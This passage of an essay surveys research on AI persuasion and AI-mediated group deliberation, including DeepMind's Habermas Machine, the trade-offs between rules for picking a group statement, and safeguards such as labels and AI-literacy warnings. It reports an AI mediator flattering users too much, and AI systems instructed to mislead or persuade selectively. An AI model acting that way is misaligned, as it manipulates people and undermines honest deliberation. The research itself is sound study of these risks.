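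Each participant first heard only one side, so these experiments do not show what happens when equal advocates debate in front of the same listener. Participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second AI that corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. That is encouraging for Mill's view that people should hear the other side, but the researchers had told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the first AI had no chance to reply.

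### Statements a divided group can accept

AI can also help people find common ground instead of trying to persuade them. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities described the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups whose members disagree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). If a small group disagreed about caning, each member would write a short opinion. One language model would draft perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another would predict how each member would rank them, and the system would count these predicted rankings as votes. The members would then rank the top few drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system would write new versions for a final choice.

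The 2024 study involved 5,734 people in Britain, who discussed subjects such as immigration and climate change, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. About 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements gave minorities weight in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them more.

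Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that people's own opinions nevertheless shifted towards the majority's. So a minority could gain space in the statement while losing supporters. In a town where most parents favoured caning, the process might produce a statement that described the objections respectfully, but also reduce the number of people who held them.

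Wording that everyone accepts can also hide a disagreement. Every parent in a group might endorse "Schools should keep order with no more force than necessary", because those who support caning think it is sometimes necessary and those who oppose it think it never is. A mediator could ask everyone who endorsed the statement whether it would allow a teacher to cane a boy for fighting. If their answers were as divided as before, the statement would not have resolved their disagreement about caning.

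The rule for choosing the winning statement also involves a moral choice. Suppose that the system predicts how much each of five people would like two statements, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Statement B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 | 6 |

A rule that adds up everyone's approval picks A, while a rule that protects the least satisfied person picks B. DeepMind researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system. The second rule seems fairer if Eve is the only pupil in the group, but less fair if she is a headmaster who enjoys caning. Neither rule helps anyone outside the group, such as the enslaved people in a discussion between planters and reformers.

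Critics object to aiming for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. This seems a fair criticism of the tool's name, but less so of the tool itself, since a group can use a draft to find out where it disagrees.

Later trials have been less favourable to AI mediators. In a trial described in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), participants rated AI about as helpful as human mediators in preparing them for a negotiation. But 37% of the AI's messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages, and some users found it too positive. People rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to AI but less important after talking to a human mediator, which suggests that those who talked to a human had become more flexible.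 The researchers then rewrote the AI's instructions so that it would challenge people more. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues at the University of Turku ran a randomised experiment on AI-assisted deliberation with about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. They observe in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* that there is still relatively little evidence about the effects of AI-assisted deliberation.

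### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to label messages that AI has written. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, labels made no difference to how persuasive policy messages were, although most participants believed the labels. Labels might even help the persuader. In experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing message when they thought it came from AI.

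Warnings about the persuader's purpose work better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this reduced belief change by about half. However, a warning that weakens good and bad arguments equally gives the better view no advantage. If it halved the number of people each side converted, each side's share of conversions would stay the same, and a society would take twice as long to correct its mistakes.

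Checking claims does favour true claims over false ones. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, an instruction to be accurate mainly weakened the case for falsehoods. In moral disputes, checking would help with the factual errors that worry Buchanan, but not with disagreements about what people deserve. People who argue from harm only because this works on their opponents would also pass the check if their facts were right.

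Equal access to advocates would stop the rich from having the only good ones. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that some companies' models are more persuasive than others (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*), so each side would need an equally persuasive one. Hackenburg and colleagues add that equal access could still leave power with the companies that build the systems, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. A public body could commission advocates for both sides and require each to answer the other in front of the same audience. Someone would still have to decide which sides deserved an advocate, as with official advocates for neglected interests.

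Tools that track advocates' accuracy, like published records of columnists' predictions, could help listeners who cannot spot false claims themselves. A score based only on whether each claim is true would miss true facts selected to mislead. The opposing advocate could therefore also name the most important fact left out, and the record could show how often independent checkers agreed.

Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. Such an audit could reveal that a company had begun to favour one side of a moral dispute, but not whether the old answers were better. If a chatbot in 1958 had suddenly begun to defend interracial marriage, most auditors would probably have reported it as biased.
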